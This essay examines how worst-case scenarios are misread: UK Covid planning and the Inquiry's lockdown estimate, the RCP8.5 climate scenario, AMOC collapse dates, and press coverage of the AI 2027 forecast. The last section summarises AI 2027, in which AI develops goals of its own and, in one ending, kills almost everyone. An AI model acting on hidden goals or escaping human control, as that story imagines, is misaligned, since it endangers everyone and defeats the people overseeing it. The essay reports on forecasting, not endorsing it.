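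If any of the gloomy assumptions was wrong, this advice was bad. A country that expects a vaccine within a year has good reason to suppress the virus and wait, and the UK began vaccinating people that December. SAGE usually justifies worst-case planning by arguing that preparing for the worst also prepares you for anything milder. That is true of hospital beds, because spare beds do little harm in a mild epidemic, but it isn't true when the milder future calls for a different strategy.

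One could reply that a terrible second wave did come that winter, as SAGE had feared, and the official death toll had reached 124,288 by 1 March 2021. Birch answers that even this wave fell well short of producing herd immunity, as another wave in summer 2021 showed, and that the original strategy would have meant accepting a far larger wave in the first summer. This seems right, although no one can observe the alternative, and the original strategy would have looked better if vaccines had taken longer.

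The scenario was also too optimistic in places. An R of 2.4 was near the low end of serious estimates at the time, and SAGE took it to mean that cases would double every four to six days. Later modelling that Birch cites puts total infections in England at 20,000 to 28,000 by 2 March and 1.9 to 2.3 million by 23 March, which implies a doubling about every 3.3 days. Had infections doubled every five days, England would have had roughly 440,000 by 23 March, about a fifth of the later estimate. SAGE had also expected surveillance to reveal an epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before its peak. A minister who took the scenario for the worst plausible future was therefore looking at a slower epidemic than the real one.

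Birch suggests using a different kind of scenario, pessimistic about every assumption, to show how bad things could get, and letting neither kind dominate strategy. Bradley and Roussos go further and argue that no worst case can justify a national policy. A hospital manager can reasonably use one to decide how many beds to clear, since her decision won't change the size of the epidemic. But a government's policy affects how bad the worst case is, so the government can't first fix the worst case and then pick the best response to it.

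Bradley and Roussos also object that a single scenario leaves out information. Suppose that in one week every plausible scenario puts R between 1 and 3, and in another week every one puts it between 2 and 3. The worst case is the same in both weeks, so ministers who see only that can't tell that the epidemic is certain to grow in the second week but might not in the first. They would have scientists report the whole range and how confident they are in it.

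By autumn 2020, the circularity that Bradley and Roussos describe had produced an official "worst case" that was milder than what was happening. SAGE's modellers had agreed this new reasonable worst case with ministers over the summer. In it, infections doubled in August and again in early September, and then unspecified government measures held them steady until the end of October. SAGE offered ministers a shortlist of five measures on 21 September, and they adopted one, advice to work from home. Infections kept rising through October, and the government announced a second lockdown at the end of the month. Anyone who used the worst case as an upper limit would have been falsely reassured, even if they understood exactly what the term meant.

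### What the Inquiry found

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024), Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, faulted officials' planning before the pandemic. She said they relied too much on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and planned to cope with a disease instead of preventing its spread. Hancock had said much the same in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023* (2023), where he described plans that assumed the government would be dealing with the consequences of a pandemic, not trying to suppress it. People who plan that way treat the scale of the disaster as given, which is the habit that Birch and Bradley and Roussos criticise.

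Hallett's second report, the *Module 2 Report* of November 2025, covered the decisions themselves. In her statement on it, she called the response "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". She found that all four UK governments had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat, partly because of misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* attributes those assurances to the health department and adds that poor testing hid how far the virus had spread. RTÉ's *'Too little, too late'* highlighted the report's criticism of Johnson for his "expressions of over-optimism".

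Hallett also stresses in her statement that all four governments knew the virus would infect up to 80% of the population in the reasonable worst case. This is weaker evidence that they should have acted than it seems, because a minister who knows that the worst case is catastrophic, but has learned that worst cases seldom happen, may still think the danger is small. The stronger evidence against ministers is that they also knew the virus had escaped China, had its death rate from a Cabinet paper, and knew Italy was locking down towns by 21 February. Hallett's list of lessons includes planning for several scenarios, which would at least have shown ministers something between a mild flu and 520,000 deaths.

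In its March 2026 reply, the UK Government (2026) accepted that its predecessor had failed to respond quickly enough and to turn scientific advice into coherent policy, and it broadly agreed with Hallett's 19 recommendations. It has rewritten its crisis handbook and drawn up operational plans for each catastrophic risk. The reply opens with a list of improvements to committees, guidance and communication, none of which would require an official to say how likely a worst case has become.

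The government agreed to release SAGE papers as soon as practicable but kept some discretion, warning that sharing technical advice could sometimes cause harm. According to *COVID*, an article by someone who had access to the planning assumptions, officials marked them "officially sensitive" in early February 2020 and shared them among healthcare authorities. The public therefore could not misread the 80% figure at that stage, or ask how likely it was.

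### The 23,000 avoidable deaths

In the most quoted finding of the 2025 report, Hallett concluded that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. Ferguson had given the percentage in evidence, drawing on a 2021 paper by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 figure itself by subtracting the estimated deaths under an earlier lockdown from the actual number.

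GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson rejected the figure as speculative modelling presented as fact. Johnson had consulted Heneghan, among other scientists, at Downing Street in September 2020, before the second lockdown. Their complaint about how the Inquiry presented the number was partly right, because the Inquiry had worded the same estimate in four ways.

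| Where the figure appears | How the Inquiry worded it |
|---|---|
| Main report | "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths |
| Chair's statement | "the evidence suggests" that deaths "would have been reduced" |
| "In Brief" summary | "Modelling shows" that there "would have been" fewer deaths |
| Executive summary | "modelling has established" that deaths "would have been reduced" |

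The main report runs to 800 pages, so most people who saw the figure probably saw one of the more confident versions. A model can't establish what would have happened under an earlier lockdown. Knock and colleagues put first-wave deaths at about 48,600 and estimated that locking down earlier could have cut them to 25,600, with a 95% interval from 15,900 to 38,400. Even if every assumption in the model is right, an earlier lockdown could have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

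On 19 February 2026 Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote a letter titled *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. He took no position on whether the lockdown had come too late, but objected that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated confidence in the estimate, because the assumptions behind a model add uncertainty beyond its calculated interval.

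He had also found that the executive summary misdescribed the number. It attributed the 23,000 to imposing the mandatory lockdown a week earlier, but Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both the lockdown of 23 March and the voluntary measures that the government announced on 16 March. In the modelled scenario, people began keeping their distance on 9 March and the lockdown followed on 16 March. If the voluntary measures slowed the virus at all, a lockdown on 16 March without them beforehand would have saved fewer lives than the model calculated.

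The voluntary measures may have done a good deal to reduce infections. The Independent reported that an analysis by the statistician Simon Wood put the peak of UK infections at about 19 to 21 March, before the mandatory lockdown began. The newspaper also noted that infections fell fastest around 24 to 26 March, just after it began, and that if they had stayed level at their peak, about 2,000 people a day would have caught a fatal infection. Wood's timing therefore doesn't prove that the lockdown was useless, but it makes it important to know which measures the modellers had moved.

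Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted part of the criticism in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He agreed that "established" was too definitive, blamed the attempt to condense a very long report, and promised stricter checks on statistics in future summaries. He didn't think the point about voluntary measures changed the position, partly because Knock's paper hadn't made clear how it treated them. He wrote that Hallett's finding rested on all the evidence before her, not on one model. That defence works for the claim that an earlier lockdown would have saved many lives, but not for the number 23,000, which came from the model alone.

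Connah thought the main report's language was more appropriate, and it is more cautious. But Teigen found in experiments that people tend to use "could" for the highest value in a range, so a reader may take "could have led to a reduction of 23,000 deaths" to mean that 23,000 was the most lives an earlier lockdown could have saved. In Knock's model, it was the central estimate.

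## How a climate worst case came to be read as the expected future

Energy modellers drew up RCP8.5, a path of very high greenhouse gas emissions, to represent the upper end of what might happen. Over the following decade, scientists, journalists and officials often treated it as the path the world was on.

### The highest of four paths

Climate modellers can run only a few emission paths through their models. Around 2010, energy researchers gave them four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, to use for the IPCC's 2013 report. The number in each name is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that the atmosphere would be trapping by 2100. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, note that some people mistake it for degrees of warming.

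*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) described the highest path. It assumed that the population reaches 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly and no government adopts a climate policy. Energy efficiency improves by 0.5% a year, half the historical rate, and renewable energy improves only modestly. As a result, energy demand almost triples and coal use rises almost tenfold.

RCP8.5 had higher emissions than about 90% of the no-policy scenarios that researchers had published, as the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather explains in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (2019). This doesn't mean there was a 10% chance of higher emissions, because the published scenarios reflect what modellers chose to explore. The creators of the RCPs said they attached no likelihood to any of the RCPs, but they clearly didn't intend RCP8.5 as the middle, since it was near the top of the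 published range.

Most people came across the scenario as a temperature, which made it easier to misread. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100 under RCP8.5, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C. This was a central estimate of how the climate would respond to those emissions, and only the emissions were extreme. It was as if the engineer had published her median date for the dam's failure on the assumption that the reservoir would always be full. A journalist could accurately quote the scientists' "best estimate" and still leave readers expecting a future that the scientists did not expect.

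### "Business as usual"

Riahi and colleagues, who created the RCP8.5 scenario, misleadingly called it "a relatively conservative business as usual case". They meant that it was one of the higher paths among many that the world might take without climate policy. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

The design of the set also encouraged the mistake. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four paths that included no climate policy, so it was the obvious choice for researchers who wanted to compare a world with policy to one without it. The modellers had planned to follow up with a fuller set of social and economic scenarios showing how widely no-policy futures could differ, but they published those in 2017, about five years late. By then, hundreds of papers had called RCP8.5 "business as usual".

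Scientists also had good reasons to use an extreme scenario such as RCP8.5. Strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation, so a study of its effects gets a clearer result. Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, gives another reason in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026). The IPCC wanted to describe a world 3 or 4°C warmer by averaging many models, and enough models reached those temperatures only under the highest emissions. Neither use requires the scenario to be likely. But a study that uses RCP8.5 for its clear signal will report dramatic effects, and a news story about the study may not mention why the researchers chose that scenario.

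Some people defended the phrase by saying that emissions were following the RCP8.5 path, as the US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment prominently claimed. But Glen Peters, an energy and climate researcher in Oslo, told Hausfather that every scenario looks on track in its early years, because modellers start them all from the same point. Emissions did roughly follow RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Their growth then slowed, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the middle paths.

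In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) called the misuse of scenarios in climate research "pervasive and consequential". They compared it to breast cancer research in 2007, when erroneous studies stayed in the literature and kept misleading scientists. The Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant later checked its archive and found 54 articles about studies that used RCP8.5.

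### The attempt to correct it

In December 2019, Hausfather and Justin Ritchie argued that the world was on track for about 3°C of warming by 2100. Axios' *Rethinking how we describe "business as usual" on climate change* (2019) quoted them as saying this was well short of the 4 to 5°C in many "business as usual" scenarios. The following month, in *Emissions*, a Nature commentary, Hausfather and Peters (2020) told researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They thought more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

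At least one report of the commentary made the opposite error and presented an expected outcome as the worst case. According to Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, Hausfather and Peters had said that the "worst case climate outcome would more likely be" a rise of about 3°C. Their 3°C was an estimate of where current policies were leading. A reader would have learned that 4.5°C was no longer the expected outcome, but would also have concluded that warming much above 3°C was impossible.

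Other scientists worried about how people would use the correction. Climate scientist Michael Mann's *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) says that a Wall Street Journal opinion piece had already used Hausfather's argument to dismiss the need for rapid emission cuts. Schmidt was happy to drop the term "business as usual", but wrote on the blog RealClimate (2020) that doing so was "just not very substantive".

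That August, Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 in *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020) as the most appropriate scenario for assessing risks up to 2050. Of the four RCPs, it best matched the world's total emissions between 2005 and 2020. But by 2050, the totals they expected were midway between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5, according to a summary by TABLE, a research platform on food systems. Their argument supports using RCP8.5 for a study of the 2030s, but it gives little support to the 4.3°C figure, which is for the end of the century.

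In 2022 the IPCC said that RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, were not typical "business-as-usual" projections. AEI's *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters* quotes the IPCC's further statement that high-end scenarios had become "considerably less likely" but could not be ruled out.

### April and May 2026

Climate modellers have now dropped the scenario. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published seven new emission scenarios for the next generation of climate models, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 to have "become implausible", because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies and emissions had grown more slowly. At the low end, they concluded that the world could no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C of warming.

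The CMIP7 "High" scenario assumes the highest emissions its designers considered plausible, in a world where governments roll back existing policies. "Medium" keeps the policies of 2025 in place for the rest of the century. Hausfather ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model for *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026).

| Scenario | Assumption about climate policy | Median warming in 2100 | 5th to 95th percentile |
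|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 (2011) | None | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| High (2026) | Governments undo current policies | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium (2026) | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| Low (2026) | Rapid strengthening | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |

Van Vuuren and colleagues tried to prevent the same mistake with their seven scenarios. They wrote that High is "not a 'business-as-usual' scenario" and that nobody should consider Medium the "most likely" one. They also gave none of the scenarios a probability, because that would require subjective judgments that researchers don't widely share. This is defensible, but it leaves users to guess which scenario is the most realistic, as they did with RCP8.5.

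On 16 May, President Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on Truth Social, saying that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted its projections were wrong. He accused Democrats of having used them to scare Americans. McSweeney and colleagues replied that the IPCC doesn't develop or own scenarios and had made no such admission. A scenario also isn't a forecast, so it can't be wrong in the way he described. The Australian, which McSweeney and colleagues call climate-sceptic, wrote that scientists had quietly scrapped "apocalyptic forecasts".

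Trump's executive order of May 2025 had been more accurate. It described RCP8.5 as a worst case and said that presenting it as a likely outcome was misleading, as Hausfather and Peters had said in 2020. The 2026 post dropped this distinction. It treated the worst case as the scientists' forecast, and the scenario's retirement as proof that the forecast had failed.

The fact-checkers were right about the IPCC's role, but the answer that scenarios aren't predictions is less convincing to someone who has spent ten years reading that RCP8.5 was business as usual. Maarten Keulemans, who broke the story in De Volkskrant on 4 May, wrote on X that almost everything people had read about the climate's future was wrong. He was exaggerating, since many studies used other scenarios, but he was reacting to a real problem in his own newspaper's coverage. In *Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP*, Roger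 Pielke Jr., a political scientist and longstanding critic of the scenario, complained that major English-language outlets had at first ignored the story. Many of their readers would therefore have first heard of it through Trump's post or the coverage it prompted.

### Was it ever plausible?

Everyone in this argument agrees that RCP8.5 was never the most likely future, but they disagree about whether it was possible in 2011. Van Vuuren and several other climate researchers say that it was, and that climate policy and cheap renewables have since ruled it out. Chris Smith, one of Van Vuuren's co-authors, said, "We've now made it an implausible future." Andrew King makes the same case in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (2026) and calls the scenario's removal a sign of progress.

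Pielke thinks people who credit climate policy with making RCP8.5 implausible are taking credit for averting something that was never going to happen. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, he compares them to a father who sees his son grow a foot in four years, calculates that he will be nine feet tall at 28, feeds him well and then congratulates himself when the boy stops at 6 feet 2. Pielke's main objection is that the scenario would require burning about five times the world's proven coal reserves. It also assumed that solar costs, which had been falling for fifty years, would stop falling at their usual rate. Finally, the modellers fixed the level of heating first and then looked for social and economic assumptions that would produce it. Liebreich agrees in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, and says that calling the scenario "no longer" plausible is a "fig-leaf"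 for people who had defended it too long.

The solar argument is the strongest, because the trend was already visible in 2011. The coal argument is weaker than Pielke suggests. Proven reserves are the deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology, so the figure can grow when prices rise or technology improves. Van Vuuren and colleagues use this reasoning to defend their new High scenario, which also assumes burning far more fossil fuel than known reserves contain, but much less than the estimated total in the ground. Pielke thinks this shows they haven't learned from the earlier mistake.

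When the modellers published RCP8.5 in 2011, global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%. Even in 2019, experts disagreed widely about how likely the scenario was. Hausfather described a forthcoming survey in which energy experts gave it a 5% chance among possible no-policy futures, and a study in which the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus and his colleagues estimated a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100. The 35% now looks much too high, but since serious economists later gave that estimate, it is hard to say that the evidence in 2011 ruled the outcome out.

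Part of the dispute is about the word "plausible". Pielke and colleagues (2022) called a scenario plausible if its emissions growth was consistent with what had happened since and with near-term projections from the International Energy Agency. By that test, RCP8.5 had clearly failed by 2022. But the test relies on data from after 2011, so it can't show that RCP8.5 should have been judged implausible when it was written.

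In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) concede to Pielke that RCP8.5's tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, but say that a doubling was. For a fair comparison, they set the average of the published no-policy scenarios, which leads to about 3.5°C by 2100, against their estimate at the time for current policies, 2.8°C. By this measure, policy and technology have reduced expected warming by about 0.7°C. Starting from RCP8.5's successor would have given a reduction of about 1.7°C.

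The most reasonable position seems to be that the scenario was improbable in 2011 and has become much more so, although nobody can know which future the world would have had without climate policy. The argument is about how much credit climate policy deserves, and settling it would barely change the estimate of where current policies lead.

### What happens to the middle

The median estimate under the Medium scenario, 2.9°C, is serious in itself. It is about double the roughly 1.4°C of warming so far. Under this scenario, warming would pass 2°C around 2050 and keep rising after 2100, with a one in four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. King puts warming under current policies at about 2.6°C by 2100, and Van Vuuren at 2.5 to 3°C. None of these figures depends on RCP8.5. As Hausfather and Peters wrote in 2020, the case for limiting warming "does not depend on having a 5C counterpoint".

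But someone who thought RCP8.5 was the scientists' forecast has now heard that they have withdrawn it, and may reasonably trust their next figure less. Trump generalizes this way in his post, going from one retired scenario to "Climate Alarmism nonsense". Even someone who still trusts the scientists may hear 2.9°C as good news and stop worrying if they had expected 4 or 5°C.

Those who worry about either reaction are conjecturing that many people have had it. Mann cites an opinion piece, and McSweeney and colleagues and Hausfather and colleagues describe the reactions of the president, newspapers and internet commentators. None of this shows what ordinary readers now believe about current policies. The effect could also run the other way, because scientists who publicly drop their most frightening scenario may seem more honest. Howe's participants, similarly, trusted scientists more when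 a sea-level forecast came with a best case as well as a worst case. Researchers could settle the direction with a simple experiment, telling half of a sample that modellers had retired RCP8.5 and then asking all participants how much warming they think scientists expect under current policies and how much they expect themselves.

Readers could make the same mistake with the new scenarios. Schmidt says that banks and consultants treated the previous set as predictions, and that adaptation planners often assumed a particular path was the most likely. Pielke noticed that when Van Vuuren explained the new set to De Volkskrant, he discussed 3.5°C, a figure for the High scenario, rather than the current-policy scenario.

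Medium is also easy to misread, because it is a conditional projection. Hausfather thinks governments will probably go on strengthening their policies, as they have for two decades, though he notes that they could also weaken them. If he is right, the median across all possible futures is below 2.9°C, so saying that the world is "heading for 2.9°C" is a smaller version of the same mistake. But the uncertainty about how the climate responds is larger than the gap between the two scenarios. The medians for Medium and High differ by 0.4°C, while the range for Medium alone runs from 2.2 to 3.9°C. The High median of 3.3°C is not a ceiling, because the range for that scenario extends to 4.4°C.

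### The Atlantic in 2025

Newspapers can report a worst case as a forecast within a day. In July 2023 Peter Ditlevsen, a physicist, and his sister Susanne, a statistician, published *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. The circulation, or AMOC, carries warm water north, and its collapse could make Europe much colder. The Ditlevsens looked for growing fluctuations in 150 years of sea-surface temperatures, because a system tends to become less stable as it nears a tipping point. They estimated that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of the century if emissions continued on their current path, with a 95% confidence interval from 2025 to 2095.

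The publisher's news release said the current could collapse "by mid-century", according to Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*. But The Irish Times' headline, *Gulf stream could collapse for first time in 12,000 years as early* (2023), gave the date as 2025, with the central estimate in the line below. Peter Harmsen reported in *The climate scientist's dilemma* (2023) that the Ditlevsens had spoken to more than 70 journalists, and that the vast majority of articles repeated "as early as 2025". Peter Ditlevsen told him they were "a bit sad about 2025".

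In The Conversation's *Atlantic collapse*, Susanne Ditlevsen explained that the probability of a collapse is not the same throughout the 2025-2095 interval, and that a collapse as early as 2025 was highly unlikely. If the interval describes something like a bell curve, the chance of a collapse in its first five years is about 2%. A reader who spreads the probability evenly over the 70 years would put it at about 7%. The paper may have encouraged this reading with its wording, quoted by Common Dreams, that a collapse was "most likely to occur around 2025-2095". In ordinary English, "most likely" suggests a peak, but here it described a 70-year span.

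News coverage also misreported the central estimate of 2057. The Daily Climate's *Scientists predict collapse of key Atlantic Ocean current by 2057* said that the current might collapse "as early as 2057", although that year was the middle of the range. Scimex's summary treated the end of the range as a deadline, saying that the current might shut down "no later than 2095". Susanne Ditlevsen thought others had taken 2057 too literally, given how uncertain the calculation was. Many reports also described a collapse of the Gulf Stream, which can't collapse because winds drive it. Ditlevsen feared that people who knew this would "dismiss us as idiots".

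The year 2025 passed without a collapse. Anyone who remembers only the headline will count this as a failed prediction, although the Ditlevsens had not expected a collapse by then.

Other scientists have good reasons to doubt the study's central estimate of 2057. The IPCC considered a full collapse unlikely this century, and critics object that surface temperatures are an unreliable guide to the circulation below. Carrington (2025), in *Total collapse of vital Atlantic currents unlikely this century, study finds*, reported research that agreed with the IPCC, though scientists still thought severe weakening probable. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) casts doubt on whether the circulation has weakened at all. Even a reader who understood the statistics perfectly would have been wrong to take one study's central estimate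 for the central view of the field.

Projections of how much the AMOC will weaken still get mistaken for the probability that it will tip. In May 2026, climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) answered a question from someone who had read that there was now a 50% chance of the circulation tipping this century. The study in the news had projected that the circulation would weaken by 51%.

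### Bad outcomes at 2°C

With RCP8.5 gone, people may also conclude that extreme damage is no longer a risk. *Limiting global warming to 2C would not 'rule out' extreme impacts* (Tandon, 2026) describes evidence against this, which Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues published in Nature in March 2026. They compared 42 climate models' projections for a world 2°C warmer. For each kind of extreme event, they checked whether the worst projection exceeded the average of all the models at 3 or 4°C.

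The clearest result was for droughts that strike several of the world's main crop-growing regions at once. In 10 of the 42 models, these droughts were more frequent at 2°C of warming than the all-model average at 4°C. The result was weaker for fire weather in forests, where four models gave a higher risk at 2°C than the average at 3°C, but none exceeded the average at 4°C. For extreme rainfall in populated areas, no model at 2°C exceeded the 4°C average either.

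The comparison is between a bad outcome at 2°C and a middling one at 4°C, so it doesn't mean that 2°C is as dangerous as 4°C. The worst model results at 4°C could be far worse still. Finding the bad outcome in 10 of 42 models also doesn't mean it has a 24% chance of happening, because modelling centres often share methods and their models aren't a random sample of possible climates. But the share is too large for a planner to ignore. People who read only the average will underestimate how bad 2°C could be, while those who read only that it "could be worse than 4°C" will mistake the bad tail for the expected result. Erich Fischer, one of Bevacqua's co-authors, told Tandon that an outcome "somewhere in the middle" was still more likely.

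The study also found that the models with the worst droughts were not the ones with the worst fires or rainfall, so a planner who used one pessimistic model for everything would miss some of the dangers. Bevacqua and colleagues warn that a large international project on the effects of climate change uses a small subset of models, which probably leaves out both the best and the worst outcomes.

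## How the press reported the AI 2027 scenario

Van Vuuren and colleagues refused to say which of their climate scenarios was the most likely, but a small group of AI forecasters named 2027 as the most likely year. Newspapers reported this as a firm prediction, and later as one the group had withdrawn.

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop up to 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to work at OpenAI. Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging. In the story, AI agents get better at writing code in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they take over coding and then AI research at OpenBrain, a fictional company, and each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. By December the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people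 at every cognitive task.

The story then has two endings. A committee of officials and executives sees signs that the AI has goals of its own and must decide whether to slow down. If the committee races on, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. If it slows down, people switch to safer methods and keep control. US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and it drew attention from AI researchers and the media.

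### What the authors said it was

On the scenario's website, the team called it "our best guess" about the effects of superhuman AI, gave "predictive accuracy" as the goal, and noted that a concrete story could depict only one of many possible futures. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, was more exact. He subtitled it "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research starts to feed on itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and other members of the team had medians up to the early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one in five chance that events move at least that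 fast.

These descriptions are compatible. The dam's most likely year of failure had only a 14% chance and came well before the median. Similarly, 2027 could be the most likely single year for superhuman AI even though the authors thought superhuman AI would probably come later. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, that nearly everyone on the team had put 2027 at or close to the most likely year. But a reader who sees "best guess" will probably take the date for the middle of the forecast, and one who sees "80th percentile fast" will place it nearer the edge. The team added a note to the website on 22 November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings, saying that 2027 had been its modal year and that its medians had been "somewhat longer". The AI Futures Project says that the scenario had already emphasised its uncertainty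 several times, and that the note was meant to make this even clearer.

### How the medians moved

The AI Futures Project has since published a record of both men's medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The group now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and calls it Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
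|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Small changes in the table mean little. When a forecaster gave only a year, the AI Futures Project assumed he meant the middle of it, so on its graph Kokotajlo's median moves half a year later between November and January, and Lifland's half a year earlier. Both men may just have given more precise dates. The milestone also varies slightly, since Kokotajlo's 2028 comes from Alexander's remark about the intelligence explosion.

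The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both medians had moved a year and a half earlier, and I subtracted that amount to get the last row. The group had found that AI was improving at long coding tasks faster than it had assumed. In August it moved its forecasts slightly earlier again and announced that they would now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then the forecasters hadn't agreed whether to allow for governments slowing AI down, and some had been assuming that nobody would. The newer dates are therefore all conditional on that assumption, while the older ones mix conditional and unconditional forecasts.

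The latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, returns to 2027. Lifland and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive that year, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their computer model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

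The group's milestones are easy to confuse, and they can be years apart:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| TED-AI | AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
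| Superintelligence | AI exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median one |

Comparing January's "December 2030" with November's "2027" means comparing TED-AI with a Superhuman AI Researcher. For TED-AI, a 50% probability before 2028 would put the median at the end of 2027. The authors' probabilities range from 35 to 65%, so their medians probably fall on both sides of that date, and an author nearer 35% could have a much later median.

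### Three complaints about the coverage

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model released in late December, prompted most of the press coverage. It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated, an assumption that METR's estimate later undermined. Several newspapers reported a delay to the end of the world, and on 27 January 2026 the group published a list of the newspapers' errors.

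Its first complaint was that The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. The complaint was justified in the case of Inc, a business magazine. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opened by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted "the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the mass deaths come in 2030, only in the racing ending, which is one of two. The authors did think that ending was more likely, but Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone at less than half, and that many of his co-authors had been close to 50%.

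An earlier interviewer, Ross Douthat, had been more cautious. He greeted Kokotajlo on his New York Times programme *Interesting Times* as "herald of the apocalypse", but told listeners only that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. The group rightly left The Independent off its list for this error. The newspaper's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* gives 2027 as "the most likely year" in which AI could automate coding, which is almost what the authors had said.

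The second complaint was that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with a run of the new model in which every input took its median value. The Independent did this. It correctly called 2027 the most likely year, but compared it with 2034, the new model's date for superintelligence, and reported that the timeline "has been delayed". It also quoted Kokotajlo's explanation, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", without noting that this contradicts the comparison.

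The article's arithmetic should have given the mistake away. It described "about a three-year delay" that ended in 2034, so the earlier date must have been about 2031. An editor might have wondered what had become of 2027. Different pairs of dates, each taken from something the group published or said, give very different delays:

| What is compared | April 2025 | Winter of 2025–26 | Apparent delay |
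|---|---|---|---|
| Modal year for AGI, then and now | 2027 | about 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, then and now | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |
| Old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | 2030 | 3 years |
| Scenario's date for superintelligence with the model's default run | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The modal years are the group's rough figures, which Lifland gave to AXRP. He thought the most likely year had hardly changed. This fits the first row but would surprise anyone who had read only the last. In the trade press, the Marketing AI Institute also misreported the change, saying that a project that had originally predicted AGI in two years now expected it around 2030. A third of that delay came from comparing a mode with a median.

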